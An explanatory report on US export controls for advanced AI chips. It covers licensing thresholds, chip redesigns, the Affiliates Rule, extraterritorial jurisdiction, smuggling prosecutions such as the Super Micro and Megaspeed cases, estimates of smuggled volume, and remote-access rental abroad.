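| Indonesian company, serving local customers | Destination | Case-by-case review |
| Subsidiary of a US company | Nothing, if the exporter files monthly reports | No application needed |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | Destination and headquarters | Presumption of denial |
| Indonesian company on the Entity List | Destination and listing | Policy set in its entry, often denial |
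| Indonesian company renting much of its capacity to a Chinese one | Destination and end use | Case-by-case review |

If the data centre later sells the servers to a neighbour in Jakarta, the sale is an "in-country transfer" and needs its own licence, even though the servers have not crossed a border. A few weeks earlier, in October 2026, BIS would not have asked for a licence for the first row, because it was not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

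The rules as written leave few gaps, but BIS relies on a Taiwanese foundry, a Malaysian factory, a Singaporean trader and an Indonesian data centre to apply them. Each must classify the goods correctly and tell the truth about the next buyer.

### Designing to the threshold

These controls apply only to chips above a technical threshold, which designers can read before they design a chip. In August 2022 the US government told NVIDIA and its competitor AMD that they needed licences to sell certain chips to China, as Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) recounts. The October 2022 rule then restricted any chip that both had a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated much as TPP is now, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

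NVIDIA's A100 met both parts, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Within weeks of the rule, the company announced the A800, which had the same processing speed but a link speed of 400. It did the same with the H100, cutting the link speed from 900 to 400 to make the H800, which could do AI arithmetic as fast as the H100. Slower links hinder training, but engineers can arrange the work so that the chips communicate less.

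| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Status for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Allowed until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Allowed until April 2025, then licence required |
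| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test and added the limit on TPP per square millimetre, known as performance density. These changes restricted both redesigned chips. BIS also expected another round of redesign, so it created a band just below the main thresholds, which Mondaq calls a "gray zone". Exporters had to notify BIS before selling chips in this band to China. The band began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

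NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, about 1% under the first line. Its area of 814 square millimetres gave it a density of 2.9, under the second line. NVIDIA had designed the chip to fall below the grey zone as well as the main threshold. The H20 kept the fast links, which no longer counted towards the limits, and had faster memory than the H100. It had only 15% of the H100's processing speed, which made it poor value for training, but it was good at running finished models, where memory speed is often the limit. The licence requirement that stopped H20 sales in April 2025 also covered other chips that matched its memory or link speed.

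A company that sells a chip below a published threshold is obeying the rule, not evading it, and would struggle to plan years of development without such a threshold. The second redesign also weakened the chip available to Chinese buyers much more than the first, since the H800 lost only link speed and the H20 lost most of its arithmetic performance. So the 2023 thresholds worked better than those of 2022. But they were based on what mattered for training, at a time when developers were starting to use more of their computing power to run models.

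The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a memory limit in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which allows case-by-case review of sales to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, and designers can now build other chips to meet them. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the policy applies only to exports from the United States and requires testing by a third party there. An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore go to the United States before it goes to China, which temporarily puts it in the only place where US officers can inspect and seize it.

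### The Affiliates Rule

The headquarters test covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but only for advanced computing items. The Entity List, which applies to many more kinds of goods, traditionally restricted only the parties named on it. If BIS listed a company, a separately incorporated subsidiary could keep buying under its own name until BIS found and listed it too. Listing a company takes much longer than the few days needed to register a new one.

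The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 closes most of this gap. It extends the restrictions on a listed party to any foreign company in which listed parties own 50% or more, and it does the same for parties on some military and sanctions lists. Exporters add the stakes together, so if one listed company holds 30% of a buyer and another holds 20%, the restrictions apply even if the two owners are unrelated. Where the owners face different restrictions, the strictest generally apply.

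Coverage also passes down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owns 50% of company B, and B owns 50% of company C, then C is covered even though the listed company's economic interest in it is only 25%. B is itself covered, so its whole 50% stake in C counts.

The rule is based on ownership rather than control, so a buyer remains outside it even if a listed company holds 45% of its shares and appoints most of its board. BIS copied this approach from the US Treasury's sanctions office. Sellers don't have to judge who controls a buyer, but a listed owner can avoid the rule by selling a few shares to a friendly investor and dropping to 49%. Under a warning sign for exporters known as Red Flag 29, an exporter that knows a buyer has a listed owner but cannot find out the size of its stake must settle the question or get a licence before shipping.

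The Affiliates Rule also extends the foreign direct product rule. Some versions of the foreign direct product rule apply only when the buyer is on the Entity List. With the Affiliates Rule in force, those versions would probably also cover foreign-made goods going to the listed party's affiliates.

The rule has operated for only six weeks so far, from 29 September 2025 until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it on 10 November as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was to end a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027, when the rule returns unless BIS acts again. According to another National Law Review article, the rule is likely to remain a bargaining tool whatever happens in January, so exporters have to prepare for a duty that may never apply. Because the headquarters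 test stayed in force throughout, the suspension matters less for advanced AI chips than for goods that test does not cover, such as chipmaking parts, or for listed companies based outside the arms-embargoed countries.

### Does international law allow it?

Most lawyers today would expect a state to show some recognised link to the conduct it regulates, although the *Lotus* judgment left states wide discretion. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual list of links to data centres. A state may regulate conduct that occurs on its territory or has substantial effects there, and it may regulate its own nationals, including companies, wherever they are. It may also claim protective jurisdiction over some foreign acts that threaten its security.

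Nationality gives the United States a strong claim to regulate much of the computing abroad. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, built or planned, and found that American companies operated 18% of them by number and 48% by investment value. These figures are rough, because they rest on news reports up to 2024 and projects worth 36% of the total had no identifiable operator. The claim is less certain for subsidiaries incorporated abroad, because the International Court of Justice held in *Barcelona Traction* (1970) that a company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, wherever its shareholders live. Nationality gives the United States no claim over the Singaporean trader.

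To regulate a foreigner who sells chips abroad, Washington has to base its jurisdiction on either the effects of the sale or national security. The effects argument is that chips sold to the Chinese military will eventually make weapons more dangerous to Americans. But courts developed the effects doctrine largely in competition cases, where a foreign cartel raises prices for American buyers fairly directly, while the harm from a server in Jakarta depends on many later decisions by other people. The security argument, known as protective jurisdiction, fits the stated purpose of the controls better. However, its classic examples are espionage and counterfeiting another state's money, which nearly every country treats as crimes, whereas selling a computer is lawful in Singapore unless Singapore itself bans it.

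US rules rely on the origin of the technology, which is not one of the traditional grounds for jurisdiction. Defenders of the rules can argue that foreign companies accept American conditions when they take American technology. This argument is persuasive when the recipient signed a written assurance, much less so for a foundry that bought its machines years before BIS wrote the 2022 rule, and weaker still for a trader who signed nothing. A more general objection is that a private contract cannot give a government jurisdiction it would otherwise lack.

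On balance, the US legal position is strong for American companies and for goods in the United States, but weak for foreign resellers of foreign-made chips. The legality of applying the controls to those resellers is unsettled because no international court has ruled on it. China challenged the chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States maintains that the organisation cannot review measures a member takes for its national security.

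### The Soviet gas pipeline

European governments fought over the same legal question in 1982. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan barred companies in the United States from supplying equipment for the pipeline. European manufacturers could still supply it, and several made turbines with technology licensed from General Electric. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to foreign companies using US technology under licence, even if they had already signed contracts with Moscow.

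The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality and that the United States was regulating European companies in Europe. Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act to forbid several companies to comply with the US rules. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. Dresser France delivered them, and within days the US Commerce Department cut it off from American goods and technology.

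In September, the District Court in The Hague considered whether the ban could apply to Sensor Nederland, a company with an American parent. Sensor had refused to deliver measuring equipment bound for the Soviet Union because of the ban. The court found that Sensor was Dutch, that the ban served foreign policy rather than the kind of security interest the protective principle covers, and that the sale would have no direct effect in the United States. It ordered Sensor to deliver the equipment.

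Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, and the pipeline was completed. The dispute is a weaker legal precedent than it looks, because the United States never accepted that it had broken international law and the only judgment came from a district court in preliminary proceedings. It is better evidence of the political conditions such a rule needs, since European governments ordered their companies to disobey the sanctions because they wanted the gas and the contracts.

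The response was very different in 2020, when BIS used the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from foreign-made chips. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, one of its largest customers, and Taiwan's government did not order it to continue. Repeated acceptance of such rules could in time help make them lawful, since customary international law develops from what states do and accept as law. But TSMC could not run its factories without American machines, so its compliance is weak evidence that anyone thought the rule was legal.

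### Blocking laws in Europe and China

Since 1996, the European Union has had a blocking law that bars European companies from complying with listed US laws, chiefly on Cuba and Iran, and lets them sue for losses those laws cause. The EAR's chip controls are not on the list, so a Dutch company can refuse a sale to comply with the foreign direct product rule without breaking the blocking law. The European Commission could propose adding them, but several European governments broadly share the aim of keeping advanced chip technology from the Chinese military.

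Even for the listed laws, the protection has limits. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by Bank Melli, an Iranian bank whose German telephone company had cancelled its contracts. The court said that a company may have to prove it cancelled for a reason other than US sanctions. It also told national courts to weigh the penalty against the losses the company would suffer by not complying with the sanctions.

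China has a broader set of measures against foreign laws that apply outside the country that made them. Commerce Ministry rules from January 2021 require Chinese companies to report foreign laws that improperly stop them trading with third countries, and let the ministry forbid compliance. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of the same year allows countermeasures against people who help carry out discriminatory foreign measures, and lets Chinese victims sue them. China added to these powers in 2026 with a revised Foreign Trade Law, which took effect in March, and State Council regulations in April aimed specifically at improper foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction. In May the Commerce Ministry forbade compliance with US sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners, apparently the first use of its 2021 power. That order concerned Iranian oil rather than chips.

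The two systems had already conflicted over chips a year earlier. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on China's own advanced chips, which Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) summarises. BIS argued that Huawei's Ascend chips were probably made in breach of the foreign direct product rule, so anyone who used one might also be violating the EAR. China's Commerce Ministry answered that anyone who carried out or assisted the American measure might be violating the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

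A company's choice between two such orders depends mostly on which government can do it more harm. The Singaporean trader has more to fear from Washington if all his suppliers use American technology, and more to fear from Beijing if most of his customers and his warehouse are in Shenzhen. A manufacturer with large sales in China and American parts in its products may have no lawful way to obey both orders. Beijing can punish such a company for refusing a sale, but it cannot make a foundry in Taiwan ship a chip.

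China's legal objection to extraterritorial controls has also become harder to sustain, because China announced its own in October 2025. They covered foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths, with a minimum share of 0.1%, and included a test based on Chinese technology much like the foreign direct product rule. China then suspended them under the truce.

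## How do controlled chips reach barred buyers?

In most cases US prosecutors have brought, the chips left the manufacturer in a sale that looked lawful. The buyer claimed it would use them in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore, and someone then sent them on to China without a licence, which export officials call diversion. Until November 2026 exporters generally needed no licence to send advanced chips to either country, so a false statement about the buyer was often enough to get them out of the United States.

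Chinese developers have good reasons to want the chips. Developers trained only two of 22 notable all-Chinese models on Chinese chips, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Sellers inside China also run little legal risk, because reselling the restricted chips is not a crime there, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

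Smuggled chips cost more. Epoch AI lists one broker who sold servers worth about $180 million for $230 million, and another who charged $103 million for about $50 million worth. A developer who pays double gets half as many chips for the same money, so the controls still have some effect despite smuggling.

### The sales chain

NVIDIA often doesn't deal with the company that will use its chips. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy directly from NVIDIA, while others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo. A few large distributors also supply many small resellers around the world, which sell to the final customer.

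NVIDIA and the server builders are generally not liable for what a reseller later does with the chips unless they knew, as the EAR broadly define knowledge, that the reseller meant to divert them. After two or three sales, NVIDIA and the server builders, which have the most to fear from a US penalty, know less about the user than the resellers do.

An exporter can ask the buyer for a signed statement naming the end user, then check it against the invoices and shipping records. Smugglers can forge all of these documents, so Avellar and Grunewald expect such checks to work only against people of low to moderate sophistication.

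### False end users

The simplest diversion schemes need little more than false paperwork and a freight company abroad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges of this kind on 1 October 2026 against Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles. Prosecutors allege that Lui and others told manufacturers that their servers were going to users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies ship them from there to China. The buyers allegedly included the Chinese government.

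The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order in the indictment, for 27 servers with H100 chips, priced at about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, one of Lui's associates told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China. If so, the official learned of a shipment that broke US law but not necessarily Malaysian law. The newspaper could not reach Lui for comment, and no court has tested the charges.

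Singapore has brought a similar case under its own law, without having to enforce the American export rule. In February 2025, its police raided 22 locations and arrested nine people over Dell and Super Micro servers with NVIDIA chips, according to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with China. The authorities charged three of them with fraud for allegedly lying to the suppliers about who would use the servers. The alleged false end user was a shell company called Luxuriate Your Life. Grunewald and Fist put the servers' value at $390 million.

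### Operation Gatekeeper

*U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, published by the U.S. Department of Justice in December 2025, describes a network that did much of its work inside the United States. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Hao Global received more than $50 million in transfers from China to help pay for the scheme.

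The Wire China traced the deposit for one order through court documents. On 15 January 2025, a company called Fortune Global sent Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid the same amount to Lenovo towards a $55.6 million order for 2,400 chips. Lenovo's customer was a company in Texas, and a sale within the United States needs no export licence.

Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who had not entered pleas when the department announced the case. Gong's associates allegedly obtained chips through buyers who falsely said the chips were for American customers or for countries that needed no licence. Workers at several US warehouses then allegedly replaced the NVIDIA labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan, and the export papers allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a Beijing technology company,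 allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China.

The $160 million figure includes attempted exports, so it overstates the value of the chips that reached China. At the price in the Lenovo order, about $23,000 a chip, $160 million would buy roughly 6,900 chips. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 as having reached China, based on the plea agreement. US authorities seized more than $50 million in NVIDIA products and cash in the wider operation, which may explain part of the difference.

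### The Super Micro servers

A much larger case involves the seller's own employees. The U.S. Department of Justice announced it in March 2026 in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server builder Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

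Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to the buyer through its facilities in Taiwan. The buyer then had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. The defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly gave Super Micro false records to get the orders approved. A seller's checks on its customers are much weaker when a co-founder vouches for the customer.

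The $2.5 billion that press reports often cite for this smuggling case is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors put a specific figure on diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. They also allege that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there, so the total could be well over $1 billion.

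When Super Micro's auditors checked the stock in August 2025, they allegedly found thousands of servers in a rented warehouse. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and that the real ones had already gone to China. The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas for a US Commerce Department inspection. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates that reuse to December 2025 and reports that Sun is also accused of lying to the inspector.

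Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. The court will sentence him in September 2027, according to UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*. His plea supports the prosecutors' account of the scheme, but it doesn't prove what Liaw knew. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro, which is not a defendant, said in August that an independent review had found its current senior managers unaware of the alleged scheme.

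The table sets these cases beside three others from the House committee's report.

| Case | Value | Route, as admitted or alleged | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global (Gatekeeper) | At least $160 million, including attempts | United States to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Hsu and company pleaded guilty in October 2025; two others charged |
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | United States, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | One guilty plea, one defendant contesting the charges, one fugitive |
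| Lui | More than $300 million | United States, Malaysia or Singapore, China | Arrested in October 2026 |
| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | United States, Singapore or Malaysia, China | Two people charged in August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | $3.89 million in payments from China | United States, Malaysia or Thailand, China | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Thai front companies | $170 million order, attempted | United States, Thailand, China | Three people charged in March 2026 |

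In November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments said that prosecutors under President Trump had charged 17 defendants with chip smuggling. They were probably referring to the six investigations in the table, since those cases involve 16 people and one company.

All six prosecutions began with goods that passed through the United States, where American investigators can get bank records and seize shipments. A server that goes straight from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian buyer is harder for them to trace, so the usual route may differ from the one in these cases. Taiwan has started to bring its own cases. Its prosecutors indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

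### Megaspeed

The most contested case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia and became one of NVIDIA's larger customers soon after its founding in 2023. Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, summarises a New York Times investigation into the company. According to that investigation, 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, set up Megaspeed, which agreed to buy about $2 billion worth of NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA has denied that Megaspeed had ties to China, and the case has produced no criminal charges so far.

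US officials could suspect Megaspeed of three different things, and each would need its own evidence. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, suppliers would have needed a licence to sell it any advanced chips, at least since the headquarters test took effect in November 2023. If Megaspeed had no such parent but shipped chips to China, those shipments would have needed licences. If it kept the chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese customers, that was generally lawful before November 2026. Press accounts often group all three as "links to China".

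The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring picked up signs of possible diversion, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In May 2025 investigators asked NVIDIA for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June NVIDIA put the company on its internal "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

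The strongest public sign that chips are missing is a gap between two counts from a Bloomberg investigation, which Epoch AI quotes. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips by November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. When NVIDIA catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, roughly 50,000 fewer. Some or all of the missing chips could have been in transit, in storage or at a site NVIDIA did not visit, so the gap doesn't establish that any went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of them did.

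NVIDIA's decision to stop selling may also have left other sources open, because an internal list binds only NVIDIA. An Entity List entry binds every supplier of goods subject to the EAR. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025, according to the conservative news site RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). He also asked whether the ban covered two related companies, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. Neither department has answered publicly.

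Officials disagree about why the government took so long to list Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that other agencies had wanted to list it for months but that "Commerce has the pen". *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a report that Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the delay, which Commerce denies. RedState, citing the New York Times, reports that the Justice Department had asked Commerce's agents to pause their work. Prosecutors sometimes ask for such a pause to protect a criminal case, so the request alone is not evidence of improper influence. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into whether NVIDIA influenced the investigation.

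BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, its first addition to the list since October 2025 (The Korea Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). It also listed Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions, Speedmatrix, MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Megaspeed (Thailand). The stated reason was a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced computing products to unauthorised users or uses (Kanchwala, *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*). BIS presumes it will refuse any application to supply them (Qazinform, *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed*, 2026). BIS can list a company because of a risk, so the listing is not a finding that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

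Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. It says Alice Huang left in August 2025. US officials reportedly suspect she worked for Chinese intelligence, but Attorney General Todd Blanche has said investigators have not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. China calls the accusation groundless. The criminal investigation remains open, and a court may never decide whether the 50,000 chips are in China.

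### How many chips?

Researchers' estimates of how many controlled AI chips reach China each year have risen roughly a hundredfold since 2023. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds, or perhaps a few thousand, would arrive that year. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

Researchers started from press reports of individual deals, such as a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, whose sellers claimed a total stock equivalent to around 100,000 H100s. The researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers may have advertised the same stock, and some may have had none. The listings could also miss large purchases, because a company that orders thousands of chips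 through its own shell company has no reason to advertise.

To estimate a national total from these fragments, the CNAS model multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Both inputs are very uncertain. Epoch AI, which reuses the method, assumes between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024 and between 204 and 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying the low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high figures gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but they show why the published range is so wide. Grunewald and Fist write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a range that starts at 10,000.

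A later estimate from Epoch AI, published in April 2026, covers 2024 and 2025 together. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by 8-bit processing speed, because a newer chip such as the B200 does the work of more than two H100s. The median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power at the end of 2025.

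The estimate combines the seller count with a separate calculation from alleged diversions, which works roughly like this:

chips smuggled = chips allegedly diverted × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The allegations Epoch AI lists total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000, so two unproven cases make up nearly 90% of the total. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Taking the middle of each range leaves about 190,000, and discounting that by 20% for inaccurate reports gives roughly 150,000.

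Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected, so Epoch AI borrowed a central value of about 25% from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. At that rate, 150,000 detected H100-equivalents imply a total of about 600,000. If investigators and journalists detect only 10%, the total is 1.5 million, and if they detect 80%, it is about 190,000. Epoch AI's full calculation, which runs many simulations with random values for each input, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate.

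The seller count gives a median of 700,000, close to the result of the calculation from alleged diversions, but the two are not fully independent because they draw on some of the same newspaper investigations. Epoch AI averages them, which raises the lower bound to 290,000. This narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two calculations are mostly unrelated. Epoch AI's claim that the true figure is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 also seems too confident, since the calculation from alleged diversions allows for 180,000.

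Epoch AI's comparison with earlier work, with 90% ranges in brackets, shows more agreement on the number of chips than on their total power:

| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Both years, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist (CNAS) | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| Zakaria (the newsletter ChinaTalk) | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
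| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates are less independent than the table suggests, because Zakaria's total includes the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI took much of its seller model from CNAS. Epoch AI gets a higher total mainly because it assumes smugglers moved more of the newest chips. The Super Micro indictment and a Financial Times investigation support that assumption. The newspaper reported that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips in China in the three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, and that the B200 was the model most in demand.

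The evidence shows that smuggling is not trivial. Prosecutors in one case put the amount smuggled at $510 million over a few weeks in 2025, enough to buy more than 10,000 advanced chips even at $50,000 each. One defendant has pleaded guilty. But the evidence does not establish whether smugglers supply a tenth of China's AI computing power or half of it. The estimates also count only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

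## Can a barred company use chips in another country?

Until November 2026, a barred company often could, without breaking any US rule that officials were enforcing. Chinese companies that could not buy H100s rented access to them in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (2026) estimates that such rentals supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. The newsletter had put the share at more than a third in April, before it rebuilt its model, so both figures are uncertain. Rented chips matter more for training the most advanced models, because they tend to sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the computing power China can use for such training, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s.

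### Why renting was not an export

Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully buys 1,000 H100s and rents them to a developer in Hangzhou, which sends its training data to the chips in Johor and downloads the finished weights. The data came from China and the weights are the developer's own work, so nothing controlled by US export law has gone to China. The developer still gets nearly all the benefit of owning the chips.

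Officials knew about this by October 2023, when BIS tightened its chip rules and asked for public comments on the risks of "infrastructure as a service", or renting out computing power. The headquarters test in those rules applied to chips supplied "for an entity" based in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rules did not say explicitly whether "for" included renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of AI chip importers as companies there built data centres to sell computing power into China. Import figures cannot show how many of these chips were for rental, because smugglers also moved chips through the same countries.

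### Who rented, and was it lawful?

Large Chinese companies could become customers of large American cloud providers. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Patel cited no contracts, but he was describing a lawful business that the companies had little reason to hide.

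Smaller companies used local partners. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought 32 racks of NVIDIA's GB200 chips for about $100 million, and that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was to use them. Each rack holds 72 chips, so the order came to about 2,300. Exporters did not then need a licence to sell the chips to Indonesia, and the buyer was Indosat rather than INF Tech.

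The same newspaper had described a more furtive case in June 2025. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase holding 15 hard drives of training data, because sending so much data over the internet would have been slow and conspicuous. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with NVIDIA chips in a Malaysian data centre. The employer first signed through a subsidiary in Singapore. When checks there became stricter, it registered a Malaysian company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The rental was probably lawful as companies understood the rules at the time, but the new company made it harder to see who the customer was.

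A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could rent a cluster, but because of the headquarters test it could not buy one unless the seller had a licence.

### Attempts to close the gap before November 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited remote access mostly by capping the number of chips abroad. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* describes a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, for each country that was neither among the closest US allies nor under an arms embargo. A government could double its country's quota by giving the US government certain assurances. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also covered models trained on rented chips, warning cloud providers that if they helped a foreign company train a model whose weights BIS controlled, they risked aiding an illegal export of those weights.

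In May 2025, BIS replaced the scheme with a narrower warning. According to Mondaq, BIS would treat the training of AI models for Chinese companies as a sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A provider that ignored the warning risked being added to the Entity List. But a Chinese company training a shopping assistant presented neither danger, so its provider could reasonably keep serving it.

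Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to an item the same way it controls the item's export. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, but it was still not law on 18 November, according to WilmerHale. It will lapse unless it is enacted before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

The BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the test for buying chips is where a company is headquartered, but it left a Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor free to rent them. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS also said that "until further notice" genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using the chips they already had.

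Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS reviews some weaker chips case by case only if they are going to China or Macau, and presumes it will refuse sales to Chinese companies elsewhere. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of approval to buy an H200 for use in Shenzhen than for its subsidiary in Johor, where American officials might find it easier to inspect the chip.

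### The November 2026 rule

BIS published its rule on remote access on 19 November 2026, and it took effect the same day. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

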